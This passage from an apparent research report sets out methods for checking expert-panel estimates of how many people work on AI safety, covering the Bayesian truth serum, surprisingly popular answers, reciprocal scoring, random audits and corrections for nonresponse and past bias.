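For the same reason, reporting headcount and uplift separately is better than multiplying them into a single number of "effective" researchers. A reader who thinks the uplift is 1.2 rather than a published 2 can then change it without redoing the count. Separate figures also make it easier to compare safety with capabilities research. If AI doubles the output of both, safety research's share of the total stays the same.

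## Checking estimates when the true value is not published

METR tested developers' beliefs about AI by running an experiment, but no experiment will show how many people at OpenAI work on safety, and the payroll records that would help are private. An analyst can still check a panel's estimate for errors, though the easier checks catch fewer of them.

### Five checks, from strongest to weakest

| Check | What the analyst compares | Error it can miss |
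|---|---|---|
| Later audit of the target | The estimate and confirmed staff numbers for every organization | A difference in definition, or bad records of how people spent their time |
| Audit of a random part | Estimates for some organizations and their confirmed numbers | Staff at organizations that refuse or that nobody listed |
| Independent method | The estimate and a count made in another way | A gap that both methods share |
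| Internal consistency | One expert's answers to related questions | Answers that fit together but are all wrong |
| Agreement among experts | Different experts' answers to the same question | An error that everyone makes |

Payroll shows whom a company employs, but even a full audit often relies on a manager's judgment of how much of their time goes to safety. An audit of one total also tests each expert only once, so an expert whose median matches the total may have been lucky.

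Two methods are independent only if they fail for different reasons. Counts from team pages and from paper bylines can miss the same people, so agreement between the counts is no evidence of how many people both missed.

Consistency checks find careless answers. If an expert says a company has 500 technical staff who spend 10% of their time on safety, and that this makes 120 FTEs, at least one of the numbers is wrong. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as METR's developers showed. Agreement between sources is even weaker evidence of accuracy. The COVID-19 panel's experts agreed with the models of the time, and both estimated far too few infections.

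The order can change with how well each check is done. A careful independent count of the whole field is probably a better check than an audit of three organizations. Seed questions aren't in the table because they test the experts directly but the estimate only indirectly. *Validation and Expert Judgement*, a one-page note on Cooke's method, recommends tests on held-back seeds only if nobody can observe the targets.

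### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Agreement is the easiest check, and researchers have tried for two decades to learn more from it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward people for honest answers when nobody can verify them.

The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. An answer then earns

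score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

so respondents gain points if their answer is more common than the group predicted. They also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose an analyst asks ten experts whether OpenAI has more than 100 safety FTEs. Four say yes, and each predicts that 30% of the panel will say yes. The other six say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes.

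| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predicted shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 23.5% | 0.53 |
| No | 60% | 75.8% | −0.23 |

Experts have a reason to answer honestly because their own views are evidence about other people's. An expert who believes the team is large has probably seen some sign of it, such as a crowd of OpenAI staff at a safety conference. Others may have seen the same sign, so this expert predicts more yes answers than the doubters do. The expert also expects the doubters to pull the average prediction down, so that yes turns out to be more common than predicted. A doubter can reason the same way about no. Each therefore expects to score best by giving the answer they believe, even if they know they are in the minority.

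Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that the proof needs strong assumptions. Everyone must start from the same prior belief, update it by Bayes' rule and expect the others to be honest, and the sample must be large.

To see whether the method works anyway, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognized, a third of which were invented. In an experiment with 117 students, those on flat pay claimed to recognize 24% of the invented items, and those whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed 13%. Other students were offered an extra 25 cents for every item they said they recognized. They claimed to recognize 55% of the invented items under flat pay, but only 16% under the truth serum.

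*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which about 3,850 people flipped coins at home and were paid a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports without the truth serum and 47% with it, so the method removed roughly half of the apparent cheating. These participants never saw their scores. They knew only that an algorithm was judging their honesty, and that knowledge alone may have changed their behaviour.

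Later results are less encouraging. *Does Truth Pay?* tested the truth serum by asking 877 people sensitive questions. Those in the truth serum groups admitted to socially undesirable views less often than those offered an ordinary reward, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* found no significant difference between the truth serum and no incentive. Both studies deserve extra weight because they are registered reports, in which researchers commit to a design before collecting data. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for such methods in general is "sparse and generally weak", and doesn't recommend them yet for science, policy or business. Most of these methods are also very hard to explain to respondents.

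The truth serum addresses a fairly small part of the problem of measuring AI safety capacity, because most experts get headcounts wrong through ignorance, not dishonesty. It might discourage an insider from exaggerating. But these methods assume that respondents care only about their reward, and an employee may care much more about how the published number makes their company look.

### The surprisingly popular answer

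The same pair of questions can also help the analyst choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes picking whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

The paper's main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people wrongly answer "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to answer "yes". "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, so the method correctly picks it.

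To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know both figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, predict something in between. It isn't the capital, so the actual vote is 60%. That is below the predictions, so the method picks no. In the OpenAI example, suppose that 40% of experts would say yes if the team were large and 10% if it were small. The average prediction is 24% and the actual share is 40%, so the method picks yes even though most of the panel said no.

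Prelec and colleagues tested this method on 490 two-choice questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge.

The art results are the most relevant to headcounts. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The new method classified a work as expensive when only about 25% of people did. Experts who know only that most safety teams are small could similarly outvote the few who know that a particular team is large.

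*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on future events. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Events | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | Everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | High scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
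| 110 U.S. elections | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 U.S. elections | High scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 U.S. elections | People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans with good knowledge | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method's gains among knowledgeable people are so small that they could be luck. In the football study, its lead among the high scorers was two and a half games. The method made results worse among people who only thought they were experts, which is a reason to choose panelists by testing them. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight beat every version of the panel in all three studies.

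A correction similar to the one for two-answer questions exists for numerical estimates such as headcounts. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* explains that a simple average gives too much weight to information that the judges share. Suppose each expert averages a published count of 600 FTEs with their own private evidence, which across the panel centres on the true figure of 1,200. The panel's average is then 900. To predict the other experts' estimates, each expert has to guess what the others' private evidence shows. Their best guess is their own estimate, which is 900 on average, so their predictions average about 750, halfway between 600 and 900.

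Minimal pivoting takes the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction and adds it to the average estimate. Here the gap is 150, which raises the estimate to 1,050. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) argues for a stronger correction in large crowds, because the minimal one is large enough only if everybody is well informed and they have no information in common. In this example, doubling the gap would give exactly 1,200. The right multiple depends on how heavily the experts relied on the published count, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

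### Paying people to predict another group

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer divides people into groups and pays each person according to how close their estimate is to another group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be competent and honest, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method for questions with no observable answer, such as the effect of a policy that a government didn't adopt.

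To test whether the payment produces accurate answers, the researchers asked 1,284 people 10 questions whose answers would be known within a month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the true answers. Another competed for prizes based on closeness to the estimates of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. Compared with the control group, median accuracy was 0.19 standard deviations better in the group scored on the true answers and 0.18 better in the group scored on the superforecasters' estimates. When the researchers scored all five of each person's quantiles, prizes based on the true answers did slightly better.

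This is good evidence that people make an effort even if no true answer will determine their pay. But as Lehmann points out, it isn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants had reason to think the people they were predicting were more accurate than they were. Two groups of similar AI safety experts predicting each other might behave differently.

In a second study, two teams of top forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths without any new policy. The later official count was just under 379,000.

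The true number of deaths was near the forecasters' 75% quantile, so they had allowed for it. The ranking of the policies may be right even if the estimated number of deaths was too low, but agreement between the teams can't prove that. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always given their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes given estimates that differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

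### Errors that everyone shares

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward people for predicting opinion. If a whole panel makes the same mistake, each member can answer honestly, predict the others' answers perfectly and still score well.

Weaver and Prelec found an example in their own data. One of their invented items was the grammatical term "interjunction", which resembles the real word "interjection". Under the truth serum, 54% of people still claimed to recognize it, about as many as without the truth serum, so they were probably sincere.

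People can also agree without effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who earn a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, all repeat a figure from a quick web search, or all do serious research. Once their answers match, none of them gains by changing alone. McAleese's published total of 1,100 FTEs is an obvious figure for a panel on AI safety to settle on.

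*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. The students can all see at a glance how long an essay is, and if they grade by length they will agree without reading anything. The scoring method uses only the grades, so it can't distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality. The paper proves that no method of this general kind can guarantee that honest effort is always the best strategy.

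Karger and colleagues reply that a single forecaster who is known to work hard can break the lazy agreement, because the others then lose the prize unless they work hard too. This requires everyone to expect that hard work leads to the same answer. That expectation seems reasonable for a question with plenty of public data, but less so for OpenAI's headcount, because published estimates of it differ so widely.

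Private information is a bigger problem. Someone who has seen OpenAI's staff list has a reason to ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. With five people, it is 59%. Hardly any outsider has even a 10% chance of seeing the staff list, so reciprocal scoring may discourage the most useful answers about companies.

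The surprisingly popular answer handles private information better because it can follow a minority that knows more. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for ideal respondents, it is the best answer the available evidence supports. This requires that somebody on the panel has the evidence and that the truth affects how many people give each answer. If the experts in the pivoting example all overlooked the same 300 people, their private evidence would centre on 900 instead of 1,200. The panel's average would then be 750, and even the stronger correction would raise it only to 900.

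*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured a similar limit in language models, which gave 16 answers to each of 150 questions. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was among the 16 only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no method of choosing among the answers could have picked the right one.

Scores based on other people's answers therefore work best as a supplement, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends. An analyst could use them for questions about research progress, which cannot be audited. For a headcount, auditing even a few organizations is better.

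### Auditing a random part of the field

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest answer gets the best expected score even if it has only a small chance of being checked against the true value. Unlike with the truth serum, this holds whatever the other experts do. If the analyst checks only a quarter of the answers, every expected penalty is a quarter as large, so the analyst can multiply the prizes by four to keep the same incentive to work hard.

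Gao and colleagues compared two ways of grading with a few trusted checks, in which unchecked students either earn points for agreeing with one another or get a fixed reward. The fixed reward needed fewer checks to guarantee honest effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof assumes agreement adds nothing, which makes its conclusion unsurprising. But it accepts that easy signals, such as an essay's length, are a strong argument against rewarding agreement in many real settings. AI safety has plenty of these signals, so a fixed payment plus random checks looks like the better choice.

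For headcounts, the analyst could proceed like this:

1. List the organizations and put the large AI companies in a separate group.
2. Have the experts estimate individual organizations, using the target question's definition and date.
3. After all the answers are in, draw some of the smaller organizations at random and add every large company.
4. Ask each one for its staff numbers and the share of their time spent on safety, confirmed by someone with access to the records.
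5. Compare these numbers with the estimates.

The analyst has to randomly select the organizations to check, because those that volunteer or already publish good staff lists are probably the easiest to estimate. The selection also has to come after the experts answer, or they will concentrate on the organizations they know the analyst will check.

Suppose there are 80 smaller organizations and ten experts. If each expert estimates 16 organizations, every organization gets two estimates. The panel's total for all 80 is 500 FTEs. The analyst then draws 20 of them, for which the panel's estimates add up to 120, and their confirmed numbers add up to 150. The corrected total is

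500 × (150 ÷ 120) = 625

If the confirmed numbers typically differ by about 4 FTEs from 1.25 times the panel's estimates, the 90% range for this total is about 520 to 730. Sampling 40 organizations instead would narrow the range to about 565 to 685.

The same 20 numbers also test the panel's calibration. If its 90% ranges contain only 12 of the 20 instead of about 18, the ranges for the other 60 organizations are probably too narrow. On average, only four of each expert's 16 estimates would be checked, which is too few to weight each expert individually.

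The audit can't find organizations missing from the list. To estimate how many are missing, the analyst could draw 50 recent safety papers at random and count how many come from groups not on the list.

### When large companies refuse

The organizations whose numbers matter most are likely to refuse most often. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for the sizes of their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a number. Large companies have to consider competitors, legal risk and their reputations, whereas a small nonprofit has little to hide and may already list its staff.

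Suppose the panel estimates that five large companies have 400 FTEs in total. Two of them, with a combined estimate of 100, report that they have 150 between them. The other three, with a combined estimate of 300, refuse to give a figure. The total for the five depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about those three.

| True number at the three refusing companies, relative to the panel's estimate | Their FTEs | Total for all five |
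|---|---|---|
| Half | 150 | 300 |
| The same | 300 | 450 |
| 1.5 times, as at the two that answered | 450 | 600 |
| Double | 600 | 750 |

The companies that refuse may differ from the others. A company might refuse because its team is embarrassingly small, or because it doesn't want rivals to know how large its team is. The analyst can't tell which reason applies, and should report the range from 300 to 750 instead of choosing a row.

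The overall response rate would hide this problem. If all 20 of the smaller organizations answer, 22 of the 25 organizations in the audit (88%) took part, but the three companies that refused account for a third of the panel's total of 900 FTEs. Auditing more small organizations wouldn't help, since the uncertainty about those three companies is already much larger than the sampling error.

Some companies might cooperate if they didn't have to publish their own number. An auditor could collect all five figures in confidence and publish only the sum. A company that won't give an exact figure may be willing to say whether it has more than 50 safety FTEs. The analyst can also check whether companies that answered only after several reminders had smaller teams than those that answered at once. If so, the ones that never answered may have even smaller teams, though with five companies this is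 only weak evidence.

### What legal filings can settle

US nonprofits must report on their yearly tax return, Form 990, how many people they employed. Returns for 2025 fell due during 2026, so readers can use them to check McAleese's 2025 figures for the nonprofits on the list. The reported number includes part-time staff and people who left during the year, so it should be higher than the number of FTEs. A return that shows fewer employees than McAleese's estimate would suggest that the estimate is too high, unless the organization relies on contractors.

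British companies above a certain size state their average number of employees in their annual accounts, and US securities rules make public companies describe their workforce. After Anthropic's move to sell shares, its filings should give a reliable total for its staff. That total would help check Olson's count of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, but not the count of 373 who work on safety. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks but not the size of their safety teams, so someone still has to estimate how many employees work on safety.

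### Correcting a panel's past errors

If a panel's past estimates were half of what later counts showed, the obvious correction is to double the next one. A known bias can sometimes be used like this to improve estimates. The experiments in *Crowd control* (2020) started from the finding that people underestimate large quantities. To reduce the effect of this bias, the researchers chose which of other people's estimates each participant saw.

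The corrected estimate can still be very uncertain. Suppose later counts of four organizations were 1.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.4 times the panel's estimates. The geometric mean of these ratios is 2, so a new estimate of 300 becomes 600. But the ratios vary so much that the 90% range for the new organization is about 190 to 1,900, assuming such ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lower end is below the uncorrected estimate of 300, even though the panel was too low all four times.

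Doubling an estimate can also introduce an error if the later count and the question covered different groups of people. If the count included refusal trainers and the question left them out, the experts may have been right both times. Revisions of published headcounts can mislead in the same way, as McAleese's change of method showed.

Experts who hear that their estimates were too low will probably raise the next ones, so an analyst who also doubles those would correct the same error twice. McAndrew and Reich's panel, for example, badly underestimated weekly COVID-19 cases in its first four surveys but then came much closer. An analyst who had started doubling its forecasts in the fifth week would have made a series of fairly good forecasts worse. It is safer to either tell the experts about their errors and let them adjust, or correct their estimates without telling them, than to do both.

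A correction ratio from one kind of organization may not apply to another. Experts may underestimate universities because they overlook academics who don't call their work safety research, and overestimate a company because it talks about safety so much. Doubling both estimates would improve the one for universities but worsen the one for the company. A random audit avoids most of these problems for the groups it covers, because its ratio comes from the same experts, date and definition as the estimate it corrects.
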